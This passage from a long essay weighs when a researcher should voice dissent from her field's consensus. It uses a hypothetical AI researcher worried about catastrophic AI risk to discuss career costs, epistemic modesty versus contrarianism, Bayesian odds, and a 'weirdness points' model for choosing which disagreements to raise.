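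Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) provide more recent but less direct evidence from more countries. They surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries, and in most of those countries the majority agreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking. People who agree with that may still distrust a scientist who takes a side they oppose, and a survey of attitudes can't rule this out.

Some colleagues are less tolerant of advocacy than the public is. Kotcher told Eos that in scientific fields "there's a lot of normative pressure" against anything that resembles advocacy. A climate scientist who campaigns for a carbon tax may therefore lose more standing in his department than with the public.

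Wilson's views on the facts were also orthodox, so a listener who opposed his policy could attribute the disagreement to values and still trust his measurements. The researcher's estimate of one in five is harder to attribute to values. Colleagues who are confident that the figure is below one in a hundred have to conclude that she is a poor judge of the question. If she also called for a halt to the training of large models, her reputation would suffer for the policy as well as the estimate. She could avoid some of this damage by giving the estimate in a paper and leaving governments to decide what to do. Or she could support a popular measure, such as testing models before release, which people can favor without accepting an estimate anywhere near one in five.

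### The cost relative to the alternatives

Who should accept the penalty depends on more than its size. In economics, a person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than someone else would, even if the other person is better at it.

Suppose a professor and a retired engineer both think their field underrates AI risk. In a year, the professor could persuade six colleagues of this or write twelve useful papers. The engineer could persuade four colleagues or write two papers. The professor is better at both, but she gives up two papers for each colleague she persuades, while he gives up only half a paper. If both split the year equally between arguing and research, together they persuade five colleagues and write seven papers. If he argues all year, and she argues for two months and does research for the other ten, they still persuade five colleagues but write ten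 papers.

Open dissent often harms a researcher more through its effect on her career than through the time it takes, since an interview takes an hour. Imagine a doctoral student who could either persuade one colleague in a year or write three papers. Suppose arguing openly would also cut her chance of a permanent post from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, and a post would let her write 40 more papers. She would then lose another four papers on average, for a total of seven papers lost to persuade one colleague.

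I have invented these numbers, and nobody could measure the real ones with much confidence.

The example also assumes that the two agree on the goal and trust each other to do their share. The person who loses least by dissenting is no more likely than anyone else to be right.

### Who has the least to lose

Tenure protects a researcher from losing her job, the largest single loss. But the tenured professors in Clark's survey reported as much self-censorship as the untenured ones, and as much fear of the consequences, even of being fired. They may have misjudged the danger, but dissent can still put a tenured researcher's grants, collaborations and computing time at risk. It could also make it harder for her doctoral students to find jobs, and they did not choose to take that risk.

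Personal wealth helps a theorist, who can work without a salary, more than it helps someone whose experiments need a large cluster of chips. Outside funding can pay for both the salary and the chips. Hanson noted that a contrarian view with a long-standing following may have powerful supporters, and the researcher could probably find a job at an AI safety institute, where her old colleagues' disapproval would do her much less harm. But she would depend on new colleagues who had their own expectations, and if further work convinced her that the risk was only one in a hundred, she might find it awkward to say so.

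Hanson also thought that contrarian views hurt a person less when she acquires them late in her career. A senior researcher has fewer promotions ahead of her, although the studies of middle-status conformity suggest that boldness doesn't simply increase with rank. She may also have a quieter and more effective way to change the field, such as a seat on a committee that funds research, and she could lose it if she gets a reputation for eccentricity.

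Researchers who retire no longer risk most of these losses, and those who leave an employer no longer risk some of them. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. But retired researchers lose touch with current work, and colleagues who would have had to answer a working scientist may find them easier to ignore.

Temperament matters because part of what makes dissent hard is the discomfort of other people's disapproval. The students who stayed out of Princeton's eating clubs were less attentive to what others expected of them, and someone like that suffers less from the same act of dissent. In *A Non-Conformist's Guide to Success in a Conformist World*, the economist Bryan Caplan, who describes himself as a lifelong non-conformist, advises such people to conform in small ways, become invaluable to their superiors, and ask what would actually happen if they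 refused to go along. He thinks most threats are empty, and that non-conformists can learn which are real by watching what happens to more impulsive ones.

Like Hanson, Caplan generalises largely from his own career, and people who followed the same rules and failed don't write guides. He also advises against trying to convert conformists, because it makes enemies and wastes time. That advice suits someone who wants to be left alone, but not a researcher who wants to change her colleagues' minds.

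Caplan makes an exception for education, where he thinks the threats are most real, because each stage depends on the one before. The same is true of the early years of a research career. A student needs letters from two or three senior people, and a lukewarm letter from any of them can seriously harm her. She has little published work to offset a reputation for odd opinions. Even if her novel paper will eventually succeed, a hiring committee that counts its citations after two years will probably think it is weak. A small setback at this stage also affects every later competition, which is how the gap between Hanson's two researchers opened.

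Hanson advises researchers who want influence to start early. This advice therefore suits a student who can move to an AI safety institute better than one whose only prospects are within the field.

For the others, Hanson listed some safer ways to hold a contrarian view: have few of them, give them little time, and keep them away from one's own specialty. The last of these changes which of the researcher's three disagreements looks most dangerous. AI risk sounds the most extreme, but it lies outside the daily work of most people who train models. The complaint about single runs is a modest technical point, but it implies that some of her colleagues' published improvements are not real. A student might risk less by telling a reporter "one in five" than by telling her supervisor that the group's best result was due to chance.

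## How sure should a dissenter be that the field is wrong?

A student who tells her supervisor that the group's best result was a fluke should have a decent chance of being right, and so should the researcher with her estimate of one in five. She can't judge her chances by how convinced she is, because people with mistaken unorthodox views are convinced too.

### The case for trusting the field

Hanson says in *Best Case Contrarians* that when many people estimate something, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, the middle estimate is the most accurate over many topics, and accuracy falls towards either extreme. A dissenter's estimate is near one extreme, so she needs a reason to think she is an exception. Hanson gives no data for this pattern, but it fits the familiar finding that when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average guess is usually closer than nearly all the individual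 ones.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a much stronger conclusion. It holds that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge, and that she should defer almost entirely to experts on questions they have studied.

He imagined two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They share all their reasons, and afterwards Adam thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a certain tree is an oak, while Beatrice says 40 per cent. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60, since he has no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60 too. Adam finds the shape of the leaves convincing and Beatrice doesn't, but whichever of them is misjudging the leaves would feel just as sure. If Adam moves to 60 and then goes back up a little because of the leaves, he counts the leaves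 twice, since they were already part of his 80.

A larger group does better still. If people's errors are independent and have a typical size of σ, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so averaging a hundred estimates cuts the error to a tenth. But colleagues who trained together and read the same papers don't make independent errors. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25, the average of a thousand estimates is only about as accurate as the average of four independent ones.

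Deference itself makes this worse, as Lewis admits. Suppose Adam's estimate for the tree is 80, and Beatrice moves hers from 40 to 60 out of respect for him but announces only the 60. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40, then averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60, whereas the three original estimates average about 53.

Many dissenters reply that the experts are biased. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?", and thinks most can't answer. The researcher might say that people who train models have an interest in believing their work is safe. That could be true, but her friends at the AI safety institute have an interest in believing the opposite, and her colleagues may still know enough to be more accurate than she is despite their bias. She should also look for able people who have thought about the question and have no stake in it. If they also put the risk below one in five, bias explains the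 views of only some of the people who disagree with her.

### Where errors can last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, thinks this kind of modesty leads people to trust some institutions far too much. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* argues that a person can work out which institutions deserve trust by looking at their incentives. The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), begins with share prices. Yudkowsky wouldn't try to predict Microsoft's share price over the next two months, because thousands of well-paid people are looking for mistakes in it. Anyone who finds one gets rich by trading on it, which corrects the price.

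A central bank has no such mechanism. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who spotted their mistake couldn't correct it or profit from it. So the mistake could last for years even if many clever people knew about it. Yudkowsky had read economists who criticised the bank, particularly Scott Sumner, and found them convincing; he had not worked out the right policy himself.

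Incentives can show a dissenter where an error could survive, but not that there is one. Yudkowsky thought that events had proved him right. He wrote that when the bank changed course in 2013, the economy, which had been shrinking, at once grew by 2.3 per cent. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) found from official figures that the economy had not been shrinking, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2 per cent in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards.

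Barnett does not think the bank was wrong to print more money, so Yudkowsky may have chosen the right economists. But he made a mistake in checking whether he had, and the case was one of his two main examples of an outsider knowing better than the experts. Sumner is also more cautious about his own views than Yudkowsky was about them. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says he argues against the consensus because the profession needs people to do that, but that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

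### What each side concedes

Lewis accepts that few philosophers who study disagreement hold a view as strong as his, so his own rule seems to require him to drop it. He asks for an exemption, which he calls inelegant. He also accepts that it can be hard to identify the experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was impossible, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Anyone who wanted to defer had to understand something about the question to know whom to ask. The same problem arises with AI risk, where the experts might be people who train models, people who study how models fail, or people who study how governments handle dangerous technology.

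Yudkowsky also concedes that he once endorsed a theory of obesity that he now counts among his bad mistakes. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he describes a $25 bet he made against the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted. He had read attacks on string theory, which led him to underestimate how reliable theoretical physics was. He warns that someone who finds dysfunction wherever they look is no longer learning anything by looking. He thinks most people will substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, after years of work each time. He considers it much easier to choose the right side in an existing dispute between experts, just as it is easier to pick the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race than to win it. The book's final chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, calls both modesty and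 immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use either are liable to overcorrect.

They still disagree about whether a person can recognise the exceptions in advance. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and thought their bold claims came true more often than chance would predict but were still wrong more often than right. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who practises, checks the results and places bets can learn to choose well. Neither has shown much, because Lewis reports an impression rather than a count and Yudkowsky relies mostly on a handful of stories about himself.

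The researcher sided with people who had already argued that AI could be catastrophic, which Yudkowsky would regard as easier than coming up with the argument herself. Lewis would say that if the experts disagree, she should have little confidence in either side, and that her choosing one after a few months' reading hardly changes the evidence.

### A practice that nobody gains by leaving first

Hanson thinks the best case for being a dissenter requires only that she be better than others at noticing when a group is stuck, not that she be better at seeing the truth. He imagines a salmon at the mouth of a river, urging the others to stay and mate there instead of making a journey that kills two thirds of them. They would all be better off if they all stayed, but a salmon that stays alone finds no mate. The others also have good reason to be suspicious, because the journey shows which fish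 are fit, and a weak fish has the most to gain from calling it off.

A fish that wasn't weak would also make this speech if it could judge mates in some other way, could see how hard the journey was on the fish, or was young and had invested little in it. Hanson expects human dissenters to be worse than average at succeeding within the system but better than average at judging when to leave it, where to go and with whom.

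The researcher's complaint about single runs fits this. Many of her colleagues may already know that one run proves little. But a group that repeats every run five times uses five times the computing power, and will often report a less impressive number than a group that ran once and got lucky. Counting papers fits too, since if only one department stopped, it might fall in the rankings. In both cases she can be right about the practice without knowing anything her colleagues don't.

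AI risk fits less well. Her colleagues may be trapped in a custom of not discussing it, and she could be right that someone should break the custom. But her figure of one in five is a claim about the risk itself, and noticing that people are reluctant to discuss a risk does not make her a better judge of how likely it is.

Hanson adds that a dissenter's attempt can be reasonable even if it will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough. An attempt that takes a month and saves the field fifty months when it works is worth making even if it works only one time in ten.

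### Working out the odds

Suppose the field is right in nine out of ten disputes like the researcher's. She has found evidence that is five times as likely if she is right as if the field is. Many people in her position would feel almost certain that they were right.

Now imagine 100 such disputes. The field is wrong in 10 of them and right in 90. Evidence as good as hers turns up in, say, half of the cases where the field is wrong, which makes 5, and in a tenth of the cases where it is right, which makes 9. So of the 14 dissenters who hold such evidence, 5 are right, or about 36 per cent. In terms of odds,

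1/9 × 5 = 5/9, and 5/(5 + 9) ≈ 0.36.

Her evidence has more than tripled the chance that she is right, but she is still probably wrong. She would need evidence favouring her view by 9 to 1 to reach even odds, and by 81 to 1 to be 90 per cent sure.

At 36 per cent, she has an excellent case for asking someone to check the field's published improvements, but she should not tell a seminar that they are due to chance. If repeating the runs takes a month, and finding an error would save her colleagues 20 months of building on false results, the check would save them about seven months on average. Yudkowsky once did something similar. Small lamps had not helped his wife's severe winter depression, so he spent about $600 on roughly 130 light bulbs, although he could find no study of the idea. She improved a good deal. One patient can't show that the treatment works in general, but he needed only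 a modest chance of success to justify the price.

The 5 to 1 ratio is probably too high. If her colleagues have seen the evidence and remain unconvinced, the nine in ten figure already partly reflects it, and she should count only what they have not considered. People also overrate evidence they found themselves. If her evidence favours her view by only 2 to 1, the chance that she is right is 18 per cent.

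Sumner, writing at Econlib in 2022, compared this to an auction for drilling rights. Ten oil companies estimate what a stretch of seabed is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner has probably overestimated. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. A researcher with the highest estimate of AI risk in her department should likewise suspect that part of the difference is her own error.

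### Reporting an impression and a belief

A dissenter can defer to the field and still keep track of her own reading of the evidence. Lewis recommends keeping two figures, one for what she would conclude from the arguments alone and one for what she believes after allowing for the people who disagree. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* traces the usual names for these, "impressions" and "beliefs", to a 2008 online discussion.

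Sumner suggests a simple way to get from one to the other, which is to give one's own view a weight of *f* and the consensus a weight of 1 − *f*. Suppose the researcher uses the 36 per cent from above as her weight. Her impression is 20 per cent and her colleagues say 1 per cent, so her belief should be about

0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 1 ≈ 8 per cent.

This is much lower than one in five but still eight times her colleagues' figure. She could defer to them a great deal and still think they were neglecting the problem.

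She can say 8 per cent without softening her view, because that is what she believes. But Lewis thinks the impression is usually the more useful figure to publish, since other people can combine it with their own without counting anyone twice. If every researcher reported only a belief that had already moved towards the consensus, the consensus would look better supported than it was. She can avoid this by giving both figures, about 20 per cent on her own reading and about 8 per cent once she allows for how many able people disagree. She should use the 8 per cent figure when she decides how to spend her own career.

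Sumner leaves this adjustment to his readers, who know he is a contrarian. A reporter may not know this, and is likely to print the 20 and leave out the rest of the sentence.

### Tests to run before speaking

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne wrote in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) about experts who judge questions outside their own fields. They keep an expert's confidence but lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. He also pointed out that many questions belong to several fields at once. AI risk depends on how models learn and on what companies and governments will do as models improve, so hardly anyone is an expert on all of it. Both the researcher who worries about AI risk and the colleagues who dismiss it are therefore trespassing on part of the question.

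A dissenter would learn more about how far to trust her judgment from a record of her forecasts than from her reputation, provided that someone scores them. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If she gives an event a probability of 80 per cent, she scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. She could start by predicting which of her colleagues' improvements will show up again when the experiment is rerun. After 50 predictions she would know whether to trust herself on that subject, but not on a catastrophe that may be decades away.

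She should also find out what her colleagues think in private. The psychology professors in Clark's survey kept quiet about conclusions they believed, and anonymous surveys of AI researchers have found more concern about extinction than people in her department express. If an anonymous poll showed that a third of her department put the risk of extinction above one in ten, there would be much less of a consensus for her to defer to. Private conversations are a poor substitute for a poll, because the people who agree with her are the most likely to seek her out.

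How much weight a field's agreement deserves depends on how much feedback its members have had on the question. People who train models soon learn whether a model works, but they rarely learn whether a small published improvement was real, because few people repeat the run. Neither they nor the dissenter has had any feedback on AI catastrophe.

Sumner adds a test that takes only an afternoon. He would never accept an argument against evolution just because he couldn't answer it, since biologists presumably have an answer he hasn't heard. He would first need to know what they say and why it is wrong. If the researcher can't explain why sensible colleagues put the risk below one in a hundred, in words they would accept, she isn't ready to tell them they are mistaken. If she can, she might offer a sceptic a bet that Lewis describes. They choose an expert to read her case for a fee, which the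 sceptic pays if the expert's opinion moves substantially towards hers and she pays otherwise.

### Ulcers and vitamin C

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall, a young physician in Perth, and Robin Warren, a pathologist, thought a bacterium caused most of them. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Trials later showed that ulcers returned far less often once antibiotics had cleared the infection. A US expert panel recommended antibiotics in 1994, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

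The chemist Linus Pauling already had two Nobel Prizes when he began recommending large doses of vitamin C, first for colds and then for cancer. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, reported that 100 dying cancer patients given vitamin C had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients whose records they had looked up. The Mayo Clinic then ran two trials, published in 1979 and 1985, that randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo. Neither found any benefit. Pauling disputed their methods and kept recommending the vitamin.

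Someone who judged by reputation would have backed Pauling. Looking at incentives would not have helped much either. Drug companies made a lot of money from acid-reducing pills that patients took for years, which could explain why medicine would overlook a cure. But nobody could patent vitamin C, so Pauling's supporters could make much the same argument.

The quality of the evidence was a better guide. Other doctors could look for Marshall and Warren's bacterium in their own patients. Pauling and Cameron had compared their patients with old records of other patients, who might have been sicker to begin with. Even so, an outsider in 1984 could reasonably have thought Marshall was probably wrong and still wanted his claim tested in a trial.

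People tell Marshall's story, like that of Ignaz Semmelweis and hand-washing, because he turned out to be right. Pauling's error is well known because he was already famous, and few people would remember an obscure chemist with the same theory. Bouchard (2025), in *Disciplined iconoclasm*, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Readers also get a selective view of living dissenters. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a blog post by a former enthusiast, points out that readers enjoy an attack on something respectable and ignore the dull review that defends it. They therefore see the best case for the unorthodox view and hardly any of the replies.

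A commenter on that post noticed a bias in the other direction. When dissenters are right and argue well, they win, and people forget that the view was ever contrarian. Distrust of small psychology studies is an example. Counting only today's unorthodox views would miss these successes. I made up the figure of nine in ten, and because of these two biases nobody has a reliable one.

### The experts' record on AI

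Some past forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The typical specialist said 8.6 per cent and the typical superforecaster 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

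The median expert opinion can stay wrong in the same direction for years, so the researcher has good reason to defer less when colleagues tell her that an ability is decades away. If she now thinks the field is right in only three out of four disputes about the speed of progress, the same 5 to 1 evidence would make her view 63 per cent likely to be right.

Her estimate of catastrophe depends on much more than how fast systems improve. Powerful systems would also have to pursue harmful aims, or someone would have to misuse them, and the people in charge would have to fail to stop it. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat. But an expert who expected a mathematics medal to take longer than it did could still be right that people would keep powerful systems under control.

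The experts' error also doesn't show that worried people forecast better. Yudkowsky admits that he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than he expected. Before the researcher claims to have forecast better than her colleagues, she should check what she predicted in 2022.

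## Which disagreements are worth voicing?

Suppose the researcher has tested her judgement and still disagrees with her colleagues about repeated runs, hiring and AI risk. If she voices all three disagreements, her colleagues may decide that she objects to everything and stop listening even when she is right. People who want to spread unusual ideas often describe this problem using the term "weirdness points". *Weirdness Points*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, describes the ability to convince people of something that sounds weird as a limited resource. On this view, she should pick the disagreement that matters most and be respectable about everything else.

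### The budget view

Most later discussions of the idea respond to *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (2014), which Peter Wildeford published under his earlier surname, Hurford. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of them wanted their friends to give away half their income, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders. He guessed that someone who pushed all four would meet a lot of resistance and would do much better by picking one.

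He also advised campaigners to dress conventionally, because a man who promotes veganism while wearing a dress uses up some of his listeners' tolerance on clothes. They should support a less strange policy if it would do almost as much good. For example, someone who wants a universal basic income could argue for larger tax credits for low earners and looser zoning laws. Campaigners could also ask for something small and build up, or ask for something large and settle for less, but he gave no rule for choosing between these. He even suggested that effective altruists leave AI risk to a specialist institute and not talk about it much elsewhere.

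Wildeford did not claim to have shown any of this. He described himself as sceptical, thought the evidence was just strong enough to justify "some minor life changes", and asked for market research on how strange each belief sounds. He relied on three familiar findings: people resist ideas that sound absurd, they resist ideas that few others hold, and one odd trait can make the rest of a person seem odd. The first two explain why it is hard to persuade people of an unusual view. Only the third suggests that voicing a second unusual view makes the first less persuasive, and the budget view depends on that effect.

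Hanson gives similar advice in *Dear Young Eccentric*, but for a different reason. He thinks people with strange ideas overestimate how much anyone else cares about ideas. The successful eccentrics he has known wash regularly, arrive on time, meet deadlines and don't press their theories on people who aren't interested. If he is right, people will mind a researcher's strange manners much more than their strange ideas.

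In *How to be Radical*, Hanson argues that being unconventional in many ways at once also makes failure more likely. The founders of a company with a radical product often want radical office hours, pay and management as well, and any of these could cause the company to fail. If each unconventional choice had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a company that made ten of them would survive only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), even if nobody judged it for being unconventional. A researcher who tests an unusual idea with an unusual method has a similar problem, because if the experiment fails she won't know which was at fault.

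Caplan recommends conforming in small ways, and in Bet On It he adds that a new employee should spend the first year convincing the employer that hiring him was right. He is otherwise less worried than Wildeford. In *The Case for Non-Conformism* he says that most people we meet nowadays barely notice us and can do little if they disapprove. That may be true in a city, but in a research specialty a few hundred people review each other's papers for decades. His more useful suggestion is to "strategically analyze the consequences of marginal deviations" from what is popular, which means asking what good and harm one more departure would do.

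### A rule for choosing

The researcher could begin by estimating what each disagreement would be worth if her colleagues listened to her as closely as they do now:

*value* = *I* × *p* × *c* × *n*.

Here *I* is the good that would follow if she were right and her colleagues acted on it, *p* is the chance that she is right, *c* is the chance that speaking up would change anything, and *n* is the chance that nobody better placed would make the same point. For example, if *I* is 100, *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.2 and *n* is 0.5, voicing the disagreement is worth 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5. If acting on a mistaken view would do harm, she should also subtract the expected harm.

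She then has to allow for the attention she would lose by dissenting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three dissents are worth 10, 3 and 1 at full attention, and she voices the most valuable first. If each one cuts the attention her colleagues give to everything she says by 20 per cent, then after two they give her 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of their original attention, and the two together are worth 0.64 × (10 + 3) ≈ 8.3.

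| How attention falls | Voice one | Voice two | Voice three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dissent cuts it by 20% | 8 | **8.3** | 7.2 |
| Each dissent cuts it by 30% | **7** | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Only the first cuts it, by 20% | 8 | 10.4 | **11.2** |

The best number of dissents to voice is two in the first row, one in the second and three in the last, although the dissents are the same in each. To decide how many to voice, she needs to know both how important each view is and how the penalty grows as she voices more.

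If each dissent cuts the attention a researcher gets by a fraction *d*, she should add another only if its value is more than *d*/(1 − *d*) times the total value of what she is already saying. When *d* is 20 per cent, the threshold is a quarter of that total. If what she is already saying is worth 10, a dissent worth 3 passes and raises the total to 13, but a further dissent worth 1 fails. When *d* is 30 per cent, the threshold is about 43 per cent of the total, so the dissent worth 3 fails too.

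What she is already saying includes her ordinary work. Suppose her routine advice on training models is worth 20 on the same scale, and each dissent reduces the value of everything she says by 20 per cent. The total is then 20 if she voices no dissents, 24 if she voices one, and 21.1 if she voices two. If her advice were worth 50, she should voice none, since even the most valuable dissent would reduce the total to 48. As with comparative advantage, the people with the most to contribute in other ways give up the most by dissenting.

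### When does a second odd view cost less than the first?

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, compared several accounts of why weirdness is a disadvantage in her essay *The economy of weirdness*. Different accounts imply different rows of the table.

On the budget view, people copy traits from those they admire. Each odd trait makes a person less admirable, so her example does less to spread any of them. The first two rows follow from this view.

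Grace thinks that policy views more often divide an audience than repel it. Someone who calls for abolishing the minimum wage will lose some listeners and delight others. If that person then supports other free-market policies, the listeners who were delighted will probably like those too, and most of the people who would object will have already stopped listening.

This can produce any of the patterns in the table, depending on who objects to what. Suppose the researcher has 100 colleagues, and each dissent makes 20 per cent of them stop listening for good. If the same 20 people object to all three dissents, only the first loses her any listeners, so she should voice all three. If objecting to one dissent is unrelated to objecting to another, the second drives away a fifth of those who remain, and she should voice two. If each dissent offends a different 20 people, her audience falls to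 80, then 60, then 40. The totals are then 8, 7.8 and 5.6, so she should stop at one. It would therefore help her to know whether the colleagues who would dislike her views on hiring are the same ones who already dislike her views on AI.

Losing part of an audience matters less for some purposes than others. Grace says that someone who wants a job or a hearing on routine matters needs nearly everyone to think they are basically all right, while someone who wants readers for a book or money for an experimental organisation needs a few people to like them a great deal. The researcher needs a majority to change how her department hires, but she can start a group that studies AI risk with a funder and two or three good students, even if many others are indifferent. But Grace adds that people who come to dislike someone may also come to dislike the ideas they associate with that person, so driving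 away most of an audience can harm the cause.

If a researcher's view is strange only to the people around her, she can find different people. Grace compares this to telling odd jokes until those who don't find them funny drift off and those who do remain. The loss happens only once, so it makes sense to get it over with quickly. A researcher who moves to an AI safety institute can then say "one in five" every day without losing any more attention, though people there might start to listen to her less if she said "one in a hundred".

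A dissenting view sometimes puts people off because of what it suggests about the person who holds it. An interviewer who sees a candidate in a torn shirt may conclude that the candidate doesn't know how to dress for an interview or doesn't own a better shirt. If the candidate explains that the shirt caught on a bush on the way, the interviewer no longer has much reason to think so. The researcher can do something similar by beginning with "I know most of you put the probability of this below one in a hundred, and I think these are your reasons". Her colleagues may still reject her estimate, but they can't attribute it to ignorance of their arguments.

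The table also assumes that each dissent is worth the same whatever else she says. But in an example from Grace, freezing bodies after death sounds less hopeless if the speaker has also said that computers may one day run copies of human minds, because future technicians would then not have to repair the body. By contrast, some AI safety campaigners have feared that talking about job losses or cyberattacks would push extinction off the agenda. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that these familiar worries may instead get politicians to consider extinction.

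In *Shoo Freethinkers*, Hanson complains about people who back proposals for being radical and who replace his specific arguments with vague analogies. He says sceptics see these supporters and keep their distance from the whole idea. A researcher who becomes known as a general contrarian will probably attract such supporters.

The penalty for dissent may also come all at once. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, suggests in *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well* that too much novelty might push readers past "some critical limit". Suppose a researcher has three dissents worth 10, 3 and 1. The first two carry no penalty, but the third makes colleagues ignore 90 per cent of what she says. Voicing one is then worth 10, voicing two is worth 13, and voicing all three is worth 1.4. If she isn't sure where the limit is, she should stop early, because the third dissent could add at most 1 and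 could lose her nearly 12.

Grace offered no data for any of her accounts and thought several were probably partly true. She remained unsure how weird people should be, but found it plausible that many should be fairly weird in general instead of saving their weirdness for one issue.

### What the metaphor gets wrong

Some readers of Wildeford's post objected to the word "set" in its title. One pointed out that nobody has a fixed number of weirdness points. A person can always voice another odd view, but each one somewhat reduces the attention people give her, as in the rule above.

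The supply can also grow, as it does in Hollander's theory. Another effective altruist argued that Elon Musk earned tolerance by succeeding at strange projects, each of which made the next more believable, and that people who had warned about pandemics could point to their warnings after Covid-19. These examples leave out everyone whose strange project failed or whose warning came to nothing. Still, they show that a dissent that turns out to be right can increase attention, which the table omits. *Can you gain weirdness points*, a forum discussion, adds that power, fame and money free people from the constraint less than one would expect.

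Branwen thinks readers will tolerate some strangeness from writers who do careful work and have prestigious affiliations. He compares Yudkowsky with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about many of the same risks but attracted far less mockery. Bostrom wrote in a dry academic style and worked at Oxford, while Yudkowsky often used parables and fiction. Branwen concludes that writers should present stranger ideas in more conventional forms. But the two writers also differ in many other ways, and he admits that he may only be noticing that readers dislike fringe theories.

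It is even less clear that unconventional clothes and manners use up the same goodwill as unconventional ideas. In a talk quoted in a reader's comment on *How to be Radical*, the mathematician Richard Hamming described renting time on a computer in New York when he still dressed in the western clothes he had worn at Los Alamos. He tracked his waiting times and found that he was getting worse service than others. He decided that the secretaries who filled the free slots disliked how he dressed. When he dressed as they expected, the service improved. His clothes had got him less machine time, but his story doesn't show that they made anyone doubt his mathematics. He also said that, as "an old colorful character", he later got better service than other people.

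The experiments on credit don't settle this either, because Hollander's experiment and the later repeat got different results on whether early bad manners reduce a person's influence. Unusual clothes may even help if they match what an audience expects of an unusual thinker, as Einstein's hair perhaps did. But a reader involved in environmental politics thought that matching a stereotype was the danger, because listeners who see dreadlocks and baggy trousers may assume they already know what the speaker will say. The researcher would be sensible to dress much as her colleagues do, since it takes little effort, but she shouldn't expect that to make "one in five" sound reasonable.

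For some people, conforming would be much harder than wearing a jacket. One effective altruist, who had always seemed odd to others for reasons she couldn't control, wrote that the idea of weirdness points made her feel that every strange thing she did was harming the movement. It hurt her confidence and made her afraid to act, which she thought probably made her less likeable. She worried about people with unusual appearances or neurological differences, who may seem to have used up most of their points before they speak. She accepted that the idea could help people who work in policy or speak to the public.

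The arithmetic gives such people less reason to keep quiet than the metaphor does. Suppose listeners give a researcher only half the usual attention because of her accent or unusual manner, and each dissent cuts that attention by 20 per cent. Voicing one, two or three dissents is then worth 4, 4.2 and 3.6. The listeners' prejudice halves every total, but two is still the best number, so the prejudice doesn't make silence a better choice. This would not hold if there were a critical limit and her manner had brought her closer to it, but nobody has shown that there is one.

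People who deviate can annoy others even when they aren't trying to persuade anybody. A commenter on Caplan's guide at Econlib (2014) said people took his choices as a rejection of things they held dear, and he had to reassure them almost constantly. The researcher's colleagues may react the same way to her complaint about hiring.

### Choosing among the three

The numbers below, also invented, show how the rule works for her. The importance column compares how much good would follow if she were right and her colleagues acted on her view.

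| | Repeated runs | Hiring | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance she is right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance that speaking up changes anything | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that nobody better placed says it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value at full attention | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Cut in attention | 5% | 20% | 30% |

On these figures, voicing either repeated runs or AI risk alone is worth about 1.7, and voicing both is worth 2.8. Adding hiring lowers the total to 2.5. If AI risk were ten times as important as the table assumes, she should still raise repeated runs, because doing so has so little downside, and she would have even more reason not to raise hiring.

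Whether she should raise AI risk at all depends on what else she has to say. If her ordinary advice is worth more than about 3.8 on this scale, she should voice only the complaint about runs. But that conclusion depends on the numbers she knows least about. Someone who thinks the stakes are nearly infinite can make the product favour speaking by choosing a large enough importance, even if the chance of changing anything is tiny. She should therefore ask what would happen after she spoke, such as whether a student would change topic or a colleague would agree to test a model before releasing it. If she can't name anyone who might act differently, one in a hundred is probably too high an estimate of her chance of changing anything.

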